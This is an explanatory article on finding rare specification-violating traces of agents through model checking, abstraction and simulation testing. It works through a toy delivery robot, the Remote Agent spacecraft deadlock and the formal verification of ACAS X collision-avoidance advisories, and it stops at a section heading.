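# Searching for rare failure traces of agents: formal models and simulation-only testing

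## Traces, specifications and what the searcher can see

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Examples are a spacecraft's onboard planner, a computer that tells pilots to climb or descend, and a language model that operates software tools. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects what happens. A trace is the sequence of states, observations and actions in one run of the agent and environment together. A specification is a precise statement of which traces are acceptable.

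An agent may meet its specification in thousands of ordinary runs and still violate it when several uncommon events happen in a particular order. A corner-case trace is a possible trace that violates the specification and occurs only under such a rare combination of events. Engineers search for these traces in two broad ways. They can describe the agent and its environment in a formal model, a set of exact rules, and have a program work out everything the rules allow. Or they can run the agent repeatedly in a simulator, choosing the conditions of each run and checking for violations.

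### A delivery robot and an automatic door

Take a delivery robot in a corridor with five positions. It starts at position 1 and delivers to position 5, and position 3 is a doorway with an automatic door. The door is closed, moving or open. Real door controllers report much the same: ROS's *DoorMode*, a message format from the Robot Operating System, has these three modes plus "offline" and "unknown", which the example leaves out. The robot's battery has four levels, from 3 (full) down to 0 (empty). At every step, three rules apply at once:

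- The robot moves forward one position, except that it waits at position 2 until the door is open, and it stops wherever it is if the battery is empty.
- The door heads towards open while the robot is at position 2 and towards closed at all other times, spending one step in "moving" on the way.
- The battery either keeps its level or drops by one.

The robot is the agent. The rules for the door and the battery form the environment model, an explicit description of what the agent's surroundings can do. Under the battery rule, the level may or may not drop, so the drops are a disturbance, an environmental input that the searcher may vary.

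In words, the specification is that the door never closes while the robot is in the doorway. To check this, a program needs a condition on states, and a convenient one is that the door is open whenever the robot is in the doorway. This condition is slightly stricter than the sentence because it also forbids the robot from entering while the door is still opening. Turning a sentence into a formula often requires small decisions like this.

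The usual notation for the formula is linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about how things change along a trace. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, their lecture as winners of the Turing Award, trace its use on continuously running programs to Amir Pnueli, who worked with two basic operators. G means "always": G p is true of a trace if p holds in every state from now on. F means "eventually": F p is true if p holds in at least one state, now or later. (Some authors write □ and ◇ instead.) The door rule is then

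G (doorway → open)

where the arrow means "if the first, then the second". An equivalent form is G ¬(doorway ∧ ¬open), "always not both in the doorway and not open". Many safety rules have this shape. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use it for aircraft: always not both closer than 500 feet horizontally and closer than 100 feet vertically.

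A building manager would also want an open door to close eventually, which is written G (open → F closed). This is a liveness property, since it requires that something good eventually happens, while the earlier formula is a safety property, since it requires that something bad never happens.

On an ordinary delivery, the battery stays at or near full. The robot reaches the door, waits two steps for it to open, and passes through. The door then closes behind it. The same rules also allow the following trace.

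| Step | Robot | Door | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | position 1 | closed | 3 |
| 1 | position 2 | closed | 2 |
| 2 | position 2 | moving | 1 |
| 3 | position 2 | open | 1 |
| 4 | position 3 (doorway) | open | 0 |
| 5 | position 3 (doorway) | moving | 0 |

At step 5 the door is closing on a stranded robot. The door's rule works only if a robot that enters the doorway is out of it one step later. That fails only when the battery runs out on the step that takes the robot into the doorway. If the battery had run out one step earlier, the robot would have stopped safely at position 2, and if it had run out one step later, the robot would have been past the door.

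Deployed robots produce traces of this kind too. Open-RMF is open-source software that coordinates fleets of robots with a building's doors and lifts. According to OSRF's *Doors*, a chapter of its manual, each door has a supervisor program, partly to keep the door from accidentally closing on a robot. On the project's forum, cwrx777's *Missing adapter_door_request to close door (#404)* reported the opposite fault, in which a door was never told to close after a delivery robot had gone through. A developer explained that something, usually a negotiation over right of way, had made the software compute a new plan while the robot was passing through. The old plan's sequence was open, move, close, and the new plan left out the last step. That trace satisfies the "always" rule but breaks the "eventually" rule. In a later thread, cwrx777's *Lift session issues (#454)*, the same developer suggested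 that a robot might be ordered to enter a lift it did not need because two individually routine events had coincided. The wifi drops out as the robot leaves a lift, and a new plan is triggered before the connection returns, so the software plans a route as if the robot were still inside.

### How a model checker searches

Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a model, and either proves that the model meets a specification or returns a counterexample, which is a trace that violates it. The user has to supply the variables, their starting values, the actions that change them, and the conditions that must hold in every state. *TLA⁺ is more than a DSL for breadth-first search* (ahelwer.ca, 2024) lists these four inputs for one widely used modelling language. For the robot, the variables are position, door and battery, the starting values are those in the table, the actions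 are the three rules, and the condition is "if in the doorway, then open".

The tool then commonly uses breadth-first search, which the TLA+ documentation describes. It puts the starting state in a queue and in a set of visited states. It then removes the first state from the queue, works out every state that could follow in one step, and adds the unvisited ones to both the queue and the set, repeating until the queue is empty. Because the search spreads outwards one step at a time, the first path it finds to any state is a shortest one.

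In the robot model, the start state has two possible successors, one with the battery unchanged and one with it a level lower. The next three rounds of the search add three, four and four new states. The round after that adds five, including one with the robot in the doorway while the door is moving. By then the program has reached 19 states, counting the start. If it has recorded which state led to which, it can follow the path backwards and print a six-line trace like the one in the table, without anyone having had to suspect the battery. In his part of the lecture by Emerson and colleagues, Clarke stresses the importance of these printed traces and remarks that some people use model checking only to get them.

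The same search can also prove that no violation exists. Suppose an engineer changes the door's rule so that the door moves towards open while the robot is at position 2 or 3. The search now visits 28 states before its queue is empty, and the door is open in every state where the robot is in the doorway. Any trace the model allows, however long, is a path through those 28 states, so none can contain a violation. Testing does not give this kind of result, because a run could still fail after a thousand clean ones. But the proof applies only to the model. If real doors also close when the power fails and the model leaves that out, the proof does not rule out violations caused by a power failure.

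After the repair, if the battery dies in the doorway, the door stays open for good, so G (open → F closed) is false. A finite run cannot establish this by itself, because the door might still close on the next step. The model checker can, by finding that the state "doorway, open, empty" leads only back to itself. In finite models, counterexamples to "eventually" rules are paths that end in a cycle, as this one does.

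People have checked real control rules the same way. *The fridge door is open* describes model checking the rules that control the Care-O-bot, a robotic assistant in a typical home, against all the behaviours the model allowed. pakonen.kapsi.fi's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* includes a fault in a 784-block model of railway control logic. The logic locked a set of points (the movable rails at a junction) whenever it received conflicting requests to move them to both ends. The points should have been free to move once the conflict was over, but the tool returned a four-step trace in which they stayed locked.

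### State explosion and abstraction

Five robot positions, three door states and four battery levels give 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 combinations. Only 25 of them are reachable under the original rules, few enough for a person to check on paper. But the counts multiply as components are added, a problem called state explosion. A second robot with its own battery would raise the total from 60 to 1,200, and a third would raise it to 24,000. In general, n components with m states each can have mⁿ states between them. Lecture slides from the Chennai Mathematical Institute (CMI) give the standard example of ten components with ten states each, which make 10¹⁰, or ten billion, combinations.

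Emerson and colleagues say that plain enumeration, which stores each state separately, can comfortably handle around a million states. Computer hardware quickly exceeds that. Tripakis (2019) notes in *State explosion* that ten one-bit memory cells have 1,024 states, which are easy to enumerate, but the smallest cache of an ordinary Intel processor core has about 2 to the power of 512,000.

Much of the research in the field since the 1980s has gone into avoiding enumeration. Symbolic model checking represents a large set of states as one compact logical formula and computes with the formula. This made it possible to check systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised that to more than 10¹²⁰. Bounded model checking uses a general-purpose solver on one large logical formula to check only whether a violation exists within k steps. Clarke reports that this method found a bug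 37 steps deep in a circuit with 9,510 memory elements in 69 seconds. However, finding no violation within k steps does not rule out one at step k + 1 unless someone also shows that k was large enough. The gains from both methods depend on the system having helpful structure. In the worst case, state explosion is unavoidable under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

Abstraction, the remedy that relies most on human judgement, replaces a system with a simpler model that keeps only some of its details. In the robot example, one could drop the battery and let the robot either follow its rule or stay put at any step, which leaves 15 combinations. The simplified model allows every movement the full model allows, plus some others, so an "always" rule that holds in the simplified model must also hold in the full one. With the repaired door, the "always" rule holds in both. Clarke and two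 colleagues proved the general theorem, which covers every property about all possible traces.

The converse of the theorem is false, because the full model can be safe when the simplified model is not. Suppose the engineer leaves the original door unchanged and instead forbids the robot to enter the doorway with fewer than two battery levels left. The battery can then never run out in the doorway, so the full model is safe. In the simplified model the robot can still stall there for no reason, so the tool returns a spurious counterexample, one that the full system could never produce. A tool can detect this by replaying the trace on the full model. If the full model cannot reproduce the trace, the tool restores just enough detail to exclude it (here, whether the battery is at zero, at one, or higher) and checks the model again. Replaying requires a version of the full system that the tool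 can run, which may not exist for a physical machine.

Environments need abstraction even more than agents do, because nobody can write down everything the world might do. Ferrando and colleagues (2018) discuss a car's cruise-control agent that receives four possible signals: the road is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The most permissive model allows any subset of these signals at any moment. This gives 16 branches at every step, including odd ones such as the driver braking and accelerating at once. Ruling out the odd combinations makes the search smaller and produces fewer spurious counterexamples, but one of those combinations might occur in reality.

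### Can it fail, how, and how often

"Is the robot safe?" can mean several different questions, and different methods are used to answer different ones. Corso and colleagues set out three of these questions in a common notation, where x is a sequence of disturbances, f(x) is the resulting trace, and ψ (psi) is the specification.

The simplest question is whether a failure can happen at all, that is, whether f(x) violates ψ for some x. Model checking determines whether such an x exists. Falsification searches for one violating trace but does not guarantee a proof that none exists, so it can show only that a failure is possible.

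One may also ask which failure is most likely. This requires a probability p(x) for each sequence of disturbances x, based on data or expert judgement, and the task is to find the violating x with the highest p(x). The question matters most when it is already obvious that failures are possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, which presents a method for this task, notes that a car's surroundings are so unpredictable that engineers cannot eliminate failures completely, so they learn very little from finding out that a crash is possible.

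The last question is how probable failure is overall. The failure probability is the chance that a run drawn from a stated distribution of conditions violates ψ, or the sum of p(x) over every x that leads to a violation. Corso and colleagues connect this probability to acceptance and certification.

The robot example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the battery drops a level on one moving step in 100 and on one waiting step in 1,000. Three patterns of drops strand the robot in the doorway. Two of them, including the one in the table, have a probability of about one in ten million each. The third, in which the battery drops on both waiting steps, is a tenth as likely. A failure can therefore happen, two traces tie for the most likely, and the failure probability is about one in five million. A tester who ran a million random deliveries would have roughly a four-in-five chance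 of seeing no failure. The failure probability also depends heavily on the assumed drop rates. Each failing pattern needs three drops, so if real drops were ten times as frequent as assumed, failures would be nearly a thousand times as frequent.

### White-box access and simulation access

White-box access is the ability to read and reason about the agent's code or weights and the environment's rules. A searcher with white-box access to the robot example can read that the door starts to close as soon as the robot is in the doorway, and can look directly for what might keep the robot there. Simulation access is the ability to choose inputs, run the agent in a simulator and observe the result, without reading the rules of either. A searcher with simulation access can choose the steps on which the battery drops and see where the robot and the door end up, but must infer everything else, and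 so has less to guide the search and less certainty about the conclusions. Some searchers have intermediate access, for example to the simulator's internal state but not the agent's program. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) treats sampling in simulation and formal analysis as parts of one subject.

The kind of access a searcher has depends partly on practical limits. Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Tools can prove properties of a small neural network from its weights, but a network with millions or billions of weights is generally too large for this. Engineers then have to test it as a black box, even if they have all its weights.

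## The Remote Agent spacecraft controller: a hand-built model finds what testing missed

Remote Agent was an AI program that operated NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week in May 1999. It was the first AI software to run a spacecraft. Ground staff sent it goals, such as an hour a day of navigation work and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine, instead of the usual long lists of timed commands, and the program worked out the commands itself. It had three parts: a planner, which turned the goals into a schedule of tasks; the Executive, which carried out the tasks; and Livingstone, which diagnosed component failures from sensor readings.

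NASA researchers searched the Executive for errors in 1997, during development, and again in 1999, days after it failed in flight. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe both searches in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The case is a useful test of model checking because the 1997 search found the same kind of error that later stopped the software in space, while hundreds of hours of ordinary testing did not.

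### Why ordinary tests were unreliable

The Executive ran many tasks at once, and the computer switched between them at moments the testers did not control. The order of the switches can change the result even when every input is the same. Pecheur, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre, gives a small example in his slides *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*. Two tasks each read a shared number, which starts at 0, and write back that number plus 1. The result is 2 if one task finishes before the other starts, but 1 if both tasks read the number before either writes to it. The four steps can occur in six orders, and four of them give 1. With ten steps in each task, there would be 184,756 orders. A fault that depends on the order of steps is called a race condition. A tester who repeats a run a thousand times may get only the same few orders and never see the fault.

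Realistic tests were also scarce. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), who built Remote Agent, report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the best test rigs could not run faster than real time. The team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them.

### Building the model by hand

The 1997 study focused on how the Executive kept tasks from interfering with each other. A task often needs some property of the spacecraft to hold while it runs, such as the camera being on, while another task may need the camera off. Before a task could bring about a property, it had to lock that property in a shared lock table. A separate database recorded which properties actually held on board. If a task had locked and achieved a property and the property then failed, the table and the database disagreed. A background program (a daemon) compared the two whenever either changed, and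 interrupted any task that relied on a failed property.

In April and May 1997 the researchers translated this part of the Executive by hand into PROMELA, the input language of SPIN, a model checker that Gerard Holzmann and others developed at Bell Labs. About 3,000 lines of LISP became 500 lines of PROMELA. The model kept the operations on the lock table, left out nearly everything else, and contained only a few tasks and properties.

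A PROMELA program describes several processes that run side by side, and SPIN explores the different orders in which their steps can occur. It searches depth-first, following one sequence of steps as far as it goes before backing up to try another. Unlike the breadth-first search of the delivery robot, this does not always find the shortest error trace. SPIN also saves work through partial-order reduction. When steps of two processes cannot affect each other, both orders lead to the same state, so SPIN needs to explore only one. To check a temporal formula, SPIN builds a small automaton that accepts exactly the traces that break the formula, runs it in step with the model, and looks for a trace that both allow.

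A typical run explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 0.5 to 20 seconds, using 2 to 7 megabytes of memory. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and the checking took about one week. On a slide about modelling, Pecheur writes "This is the tough job!" and divides it into three tasks: translation into the tool's language, abstraction (dropping the irrelevant parts), and simplification (shrinking the relevant parts, for instance by cutting the number of processes). Translation was slow because LISP is much more expressive than PROMELA.

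### Two properties, five errors

The researchers checked two properties. The release property was that a task releases all its locks before it terminates. They wrote this as an assertion at the end of each task, a condition that SPIN tests whenever a run gets there. The abort property was that if the database and a lock-table entry disagree, every task relying on that lock will terminate, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it. In the notation introduced earlier, this is

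G (property broken → F tasks informed)

SPIN's traces revealed five programming errors. One broke the release property and three broke the abort property. All four depended on tasks interleaving in an unexpected order. The fifth made some code run twice instead of once, which was inefficient but harmless.

The abort error that matters most for the later flight was in the daemon. The daemon repeatedly checks the lock table against the database, repairs any disagreement, and then sleeps until a signal wakes it. It doesn't listen for signals while it is checking, so it could miss a change that arrives then. To prevent this, the programmers gave each kind of event a counter that goes up by one at every signal. The daemon keeps a copy of the count and goes to sleep only if the count still equals the copy.

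| Step | What happens | Event total | Daemon's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daemon checks the lock table and finds no disagreement | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | The daemon compares the total with its copy; they match, so its next instruction is to wait | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | A locked property breaks, the database changes, and a signal goes out while nothing is waiting for it | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | The daemon carries out the wait instruction and goes to sleep | 8 | 7 |

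The daemon is now asleep while a task relies on a property that no longer holds. Unless another event wakes the daemon, the task is never notified. If the property had broken just before step 2, the daemon would have compared 8 with 7 and gone round the loop again. If it had broken just after step 4, the signal would have woken the daemon. An event is missed only if it occurs between the comparison and the wait. The researchers suggested putting both operations inside a critical section, which is code that the computer must finish before switching to another task.

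The release error involved a similarly narrow gap. The programmers had written tasks so that a task the daemon interrupted would still run the code that released its locks, but they had not protected that code from interruption. If a property broke while a task was releasing its lock, the daemon could interrupt the task, which would then end with the lock still in place.

According to the Remote Agent programmers, the study found errors they would probably have missed otherwise, and it identified a major design flaw.

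### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of Monday 17 May 1999 and worked well for most of a day. It planned its own activities, made a new plan after a simulated fault in the camera's power switch, turned the spacecraft to photograph asteroids, and started the ion engine. Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the ground team realised that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the engine. Its Executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were healthy. The team used the Executive's low-level commands to collect information and then ended the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives achieved.

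By late afternoon the team had traced the fault to a missing critical section in another part of the Executive, where two tasks took turns. One task waited for an event from the other, did its work, and then sent an event back. Like the daemon, it first compared a counter with a stored copy and waited only if they matched. In flight, the event arrived between the comparison and the wait, so the task missed it and went to sleep. The other task then waited for a reply that the sleeping task would send only after waking. The two tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. A later event might have fixed the problem in the daemon's case, but here nothing could, because the only two tasks able to send the missing signals were both asleep.

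This had never happened in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the flight testbed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), or in thousands of runs on ground computers. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), from the Remote Agent team, explain in *Remote Agent Experiment* that they had chosen their tests to exercise the software's descriptions of the spacecraft, and that the tests exercised the general-purpose machinery underneath only as a side effect. The team quickly had a patch ready, but the mission's managers chose not to send it because they thought it had not been tested enough and the race was very unlikely to recur during the six-hour run that would complete the experiment. That run took place on Friday and met the remaining objectives.

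### The weekend search

Also on Friday, the Remote Agent team gave the source code to the model-checking group at Ames without saying where the error was, and challenged the group to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group aimed to finish over the weekend, before the Remote Agent team returned from mission control. Its members had not spoken to that team during the week. They knew only that the team had identified the bug from spacecraft data, and that the bug was related to messages between a planner process and an Executive process.

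The group split in two. The front-end team read the code on Friday afternoon and extracted about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday it handed them to the back-end team and explained the data structures, but did not say which lines it suspected. The back-end team spent most of its time understanding the code, and the abstraction took about two hours. By Sunday morning the team had a small model, and the model checker reported a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred in flight.

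The back-end team wrote its model in Java and checked it with Java PathFinder, a tool the Ames group had built after the 1997 study to reduce the work of translation. This early version translated a large part of the Java language into PROMELA, which SPIN then checked. It could not read LISP, so the researchers still had to translate the Remote Agent code by hand, but Java was a much more convenient language to translate into.

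### How strong the evidence is

The claim in Pecheur's slides that verification had found the flight bug two years earlier is an overstatement. According to Havelund and colleagues, the programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 study had ended, so that study could not have found this error. It had found the same pattern elsewhere, and the pattern returned in new code that nobody model-checked. The 1997 group was evaluating the technique and had neither the assignment nor the staff to model the whole Executive.

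The weekend search is also limited evidence of what model checking can find, because people had first identified the suspicious section by reading the code. Members of both teams also recognised the pattern from 1997, and these clues greatly narrowed the search. The model checker then confirmed the suspicion by producing a sequence of steps that led to the error. This was valuable because a race like this is hard to confirm by running the program, but finding the error in the full code without a hint would have been a greater achievement.

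In both studies the researchers simplified the code by judgement, without proving anything about what the simplifications preserved. Every error they found in the 1997 model was also in the LISP program, but the code they left out may have contained others that the model could not show. If SPIN had found no errors, that would have been weak evidence that the real Executive had none.

Ordinary testing found many more faults. Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months on the simpler test computers. Nayak and colleagues report over 800 in six months, and Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports in two years, including 100 about the Executive and some that were requests for changes. The figures are hard to reconcile, partly because developers often fixed bugs without filing a report. *Remote Agent Experiment*, a later version of the team's report by Bernard, Gamble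 and colleagues, states that formal testing took four half-time engineers six months, or about 52 person-weeks for all of Remote Agent. The 1997 study took 13 person-weeks for part of one component. Most of the faults were common ones, and testing was a reasonable way to find them.

Testing did worse when a failure needed several conditions at once. The team had generated tests for the planner that covered every pair of parameter values. Early in 1999 it found situations in which the planner ran out of time. One of them depended on three quantities together: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next navigation window opened, and how long the probe took to turn towards its first asteroid. Tests that cover every pair cannot reliably find a failure that needs three values. With little time left, the team used its knowledge of the planner's rules to identify 25 moments at which the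 shape of the plan would change. It then ran 88 tests at, near or between those moments instead of testing all 172,800 possible starting times. These tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of starting times.

After the flight, Bernard and colleagues recommended using formal methods on the general-purpose machinery, including the Executive's core. They accepted that this would be expensive, but several missions could share the cost because the machinery would not change between them.

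### Replacing a counter with true-or-false statements

The event counter in the Executive had no upper limit. A model that copied it exactly would have infinitely many states, an extreme case of state explosion, and SPIN could never finish exploring them. In the weekend model, the researchers made the counter return to 0 after 2. This was quick to do, but the counter then had the same value after three new events as after none, and nobody had proved that the change preserved errors.

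A more careful solution is predicate abstraction, which replaces a variable with true-or-false statements about it, called predicates. This suits the Executive because its code depended only on whether the counter still equalled a task's copy. Havelund and colleagues built a tool that does this for Java programs. For the Remote Agent model, the user told the tool to replace the counter and its copies with several predicates, including "the copy equals the counter" and "the copy is at least as large as the counter".

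The tool then has to rewrite each instruction that changed a deleted variable. For the instruction that adds one to the counter, there are three cases:

- If the copy equalled the counter before, the two are unequal afterwards.
- If the copy was smaller, they remain unequal.
- If the copy was larger, they may or may not become equal. That depends on the size of the difference, which the abstract program no longer records, so the program allows both outcomes and the model checker explores both.

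An automatic logic checker works out these cases, so nobody has to rely on human reasoning for them. As with the simplified delivery robot, an "always" rule that holds in the abstract program also holds in the original. But the user has to choose the predicates, and a poor choice produces an abstract program too vague to prove anything with.

### Letting counterexamples choose the detail

Suppose the user had supplied only the predicate "the copy equals the counter", and two events arrive while a task is busy. The first event makes the copy and the counter unequal. When the second arrives, the abstract program has no record of which is larger, so it must allow that adding one to the counter could make them equal again. The model checker then returns a trace in which the task compares the two, finds them equal, and goes to sleep having missed both events. This counterexample is spurious, because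 in the real program the copy would be 7 and the counter 9, and the task would not go to sleep.

The full name of the replay-and-refine procedure from the delivery-robot example is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and four colleagues published in 2000. The procedure can find the missing predicate automatically. Here the replay reaches a state where the copy is 7 and the counter is 8. Another event raises the counter to 9, but the trace requires the counter to match the copy. The tool then looks for other states that the abstraction can't distinguish from this one and from which the trace could have continued. One is a copy of 9 with a counter of 8, since adding one to the counter makes them equal. The real program never reaches that state, because a copy is never ahead of its counter.

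The abstraction wrongly merged these two kinds of state, so the tool adds a predicate to separate them, "the copy is at least as large as the counter". When the counter is 8, this is false for a copy of 7 and true for a copy of 9. The tool checks the model again with this predicate, and the spurious trace is gone. The real race remains because the event in its trace arrives after the comparison, and this time the replay reaches the deadlock.

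If the original system has finitely many states, the cycle of checking, replaying and refining must end, since at worst the tool restores all the detail that the abstraction removed. The tool may keep adding predicates forever if the system has an unbounded counter.

### Spacecraft software now

Space agencies still use these methods. The developers of TASTE, a European Space Agency toolset for building spacecraft software, chose SPIN as its model checker. *Model checking for formal verification of space systems* lists the main reasons: its active community, plentiful training material, good performance and suitable licence. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, Badger (2026) described work on the control software for the Gateway lunar station in the talk *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems*. Gateway's designers made autonomous control a major goal,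 and the software is a hierarchy of controllers that depends on correct behaviour at every level.

In *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs*, Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues (2025), mostly at the German Aerospace Center, measured the limits of current model-checking tools. They modelled how a satellite switches between modes such as launch, normal operation and safe mode. Each component is a state machine, a diagram of its modes and the permitted switches between them. Constraints rule out certain combinations of modes across components. For example, the payload may be on only while the satellite is pointing precisely.

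While building the model, the researchers found several unexpected deadlocks. In one kind, a component waited for a message that a constraint prevented the sender from ever sending. Some of the deadlocks came from mistakes in drawing the diagrams, but others were real errors in the design, which had too many constraints. The errors were not apparent from the diagrams, and the researchers judged that simulation alone would have had difficulty finding them because only a very specific order of steps triggered them.

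They then enlarged the model by copying components. With 9 state machines and no messages between them, it had 3,273 states, and with 254 it had 5.9 × 10⁷⁸. Within limits of 30 minutes and 10 gigabytes of memory, SPIN could check up to 27 machines for deadlocks. Symbolic model checkers could check all 254, and one of them, NuSMV, took 50 seconds. Checking was much harder when components could leave messages for each other in a queue. The best tool could then check 37 machines with room for one message in each queue, and 26 with room for three. The researchers still expect most early designs to be small enough to check.

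Their software translated the largest design into NuSMV's language in 1.3 seconds, with no abstraction by hand. This is not directly comparable with the 12 person-weeks of 1997, because the software started from exact diagrams, which somebody had to draw first. The Remote Agent researchers started from a working program, which is harder to model, although AI tools have begun to help with such work. *Specula* (2026) describes one that generates TLA+ models from system code and has found 249 bugs. Checking a design also misses some errors. The missing critical section was a detail of the code, and a diagram of the Executive's modes would probably not have included it. Havelund and colleagues argued for checking code as well as designs because code always contains more detail, any of which can cause a failure.

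## Aircraft collision avoidance by proof: billions of counterexamples from a simplified model

ACAS X is a system that advises pilots on how to avoid mid-air collisions. Its decisions come from a huge table of numbers computed in advance, so it can't be simplified the way the Remote Agent researchers simplified the Executive, by reading the code and deciding which parts mattered. Instead, researchers wrote a simplified model of flight, used it to prove where each piece of advice is safe, and compared the results with the table.

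### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the system that large airliners have carried since the 1990s. Both are a last line of defence, after flight planning and air traffic control, and are most active in the final minute before a possible collision. TCAS follows hand-written rules, and the effects of changing one can be hard to predict. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

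The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the other aircraft is called the intruder. The version for airliners gives only vertical advice. Every second, it can issue a new advisory, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". If no action is needed, it issues "clear of conflict".

Engineers build the table with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can lead to several next states, each with a given probability. The probabilities account for uncertainties such as a slow pilot or an intruder that changes its climb rate. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty. Each advisory carries a small penalty, because needless alerts distract pilots and make them distrust the system. A program starts at the moment the aircraft would meet and works backwards.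 For each earlier state and each advisory, it averages the penalties that could follow, weighted by probability, and stores the result as a score.

In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the stored states nearest to the real one and picks the advisory with the best score. It also applies online scores, which correct for factors the table leaves out, such as nearby ground. If the intruder is at nearly the same height but still some way off, the best choice may be to wait and see whether it ends up above or below.

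### Working out where an advisory is safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the table's developers to analyse version 13, known as run 13. For each advisory, they derived a safe region, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near mid-air collision. They could not prove that a near mid-air collision never happens, because no advisory helps two aircraft that are already too close.

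Their model assumes that both aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speeds and that only the ownship changes its vertical speed. A near mid-air collision occurs if the intruder enters the "puck", a cylinder around the ownship with a radius of 500 feet that extends 100 feet above and below it. Because the horizontal motion is simple, the researchers could reduce every three-dimensional encounter to a two-dimensional side view, with distance on one axis and height on the other.

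Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who does the minimum accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then holds it. In the side view this path is a curve followed by a straight line. Every pilot who complies stays on or above it, so an intruder that is below every puck along the path is safe from all of them. For a head-on encounter in which the pilot reacts at once and the aircraft reaches the straight part of the path in time, the condition is

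h < V(r − R)/s − (V − v)²/(2a) − H

- h is the intruder's height above the ownship.
- r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, and s is the speed at which it shrinks.
- v is the ownship's present climb rate and V is the advised one, both measured relative to the intruder's vertical speed.
- a is the ownship's vertical acceleration.
- R and H are the puck's dimensions, 500 and 100 feet.

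The fraction (r − R)/s is the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. Multiplying it by V gives the height the ownship would gain if it were already climbing at the advised rate. The next term subtracts the height it does not gain while accelerating to that rate, and H is the required clearance.

For example, suppose both aircraft are in level flight, 10,500 feet apart horizontally and closing at 500 feet per second. They will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally in 20 seconds. At 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, the ownship would climb 500 feet in that time, less 39 feet lost while it builds up to that rate. It needs to be 100 feet above the intruder by then, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is less than about 361 feet above it at the start. If the intruder is 400 feet above, a pilot who did the minimum the advisory requires would end up only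 61 feet higher than the intruder.

Jeannin and colleagues also derived smaller regions for a pilot who responds after a delay and may accelerate the wrong way during it, at up to a third of gravity. In the same example, a three-second delay cuts the limit from 361 feet to about 74.

### Proving the regions correct

The full set of conditions has many cases, and a mistake in any of them would spoil the comparison, so the researchers proved the conditions correct in KeYmaera. KeYmaera is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete events such as a new advisory. It applies rules of logic to symbols, so one proof covers all distances, speeds and accelerations that meet the theorem's assumptions. A model checker that visits states one by one cannot do this, because distance and speed vary continuously and the model has infinitely many states.

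The model is a short program that repeats any number of times. On each pass, the system keeps its current advisory or switches to any other that passes the safe-region test. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration that complies, and the aircraft then move according to differential equations for any length of time. The theorem has the form

p → [program] q

which means that if p holds at the start, q holds after every possible run of the program. Here p includes the condition that the intruder starts in the safe region, and q means that it is outside the puck. The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that every pass of the loop preserves. The safe region itself serves as the invariant.

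Much of this required human work. The researchers wrote each region in two forms. The first requires the intruder to be outside the puck at every future time, which makes the proof easier. The second consists of plain inequalities like the one above, which a computer can check quickly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* that software could in principle derive the inequalities from the first form but would take unreasonably long, so they derived them by hand from the geometry and then proved the two forms equivalent.

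### Checking 648 billion table entries

The table covers 698,819 combinations of horizontal distance, relative speed and angle, each with 928,125 combinations of height, vertical speeds and previous advisory, for a total of 648,591,384,375 grid points. At each point, a program looked up the advisory and checked whether it met the safe-region condition. Because the proof already covered all possible futures, each check was simple arithmetic.

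With a three-second pilot delay, the comparison flagged 15,160,434,734 points, or 2.3%, where the table's advisory failed the check but another advisory would have passed. Jeannin and colleagues describe the remaining 97.7% as "safe or unresolvable". At an unresolvable point, no advisory passes, so the aircraft may collide whichever one the table gives.

The 2016 paper counts the unresolvable states separately, but only among the roughly 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". With a three-second delay and the same limit on wrong-way acceleration, about 15 billion of these were counterexamples and 11.6 billion were unresolvable. The remaining 170 billion or so (86%) passed.

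These percentages are not failure probabilities, because the designers placed grid points closer together where they expected more danger, and the grid includes states that aircraft seldom reach. In one published counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 10,000 feet per minute, twice the highest rate the researchers give for a typical encounter.

### A "do not climb" advisory that causes the danger

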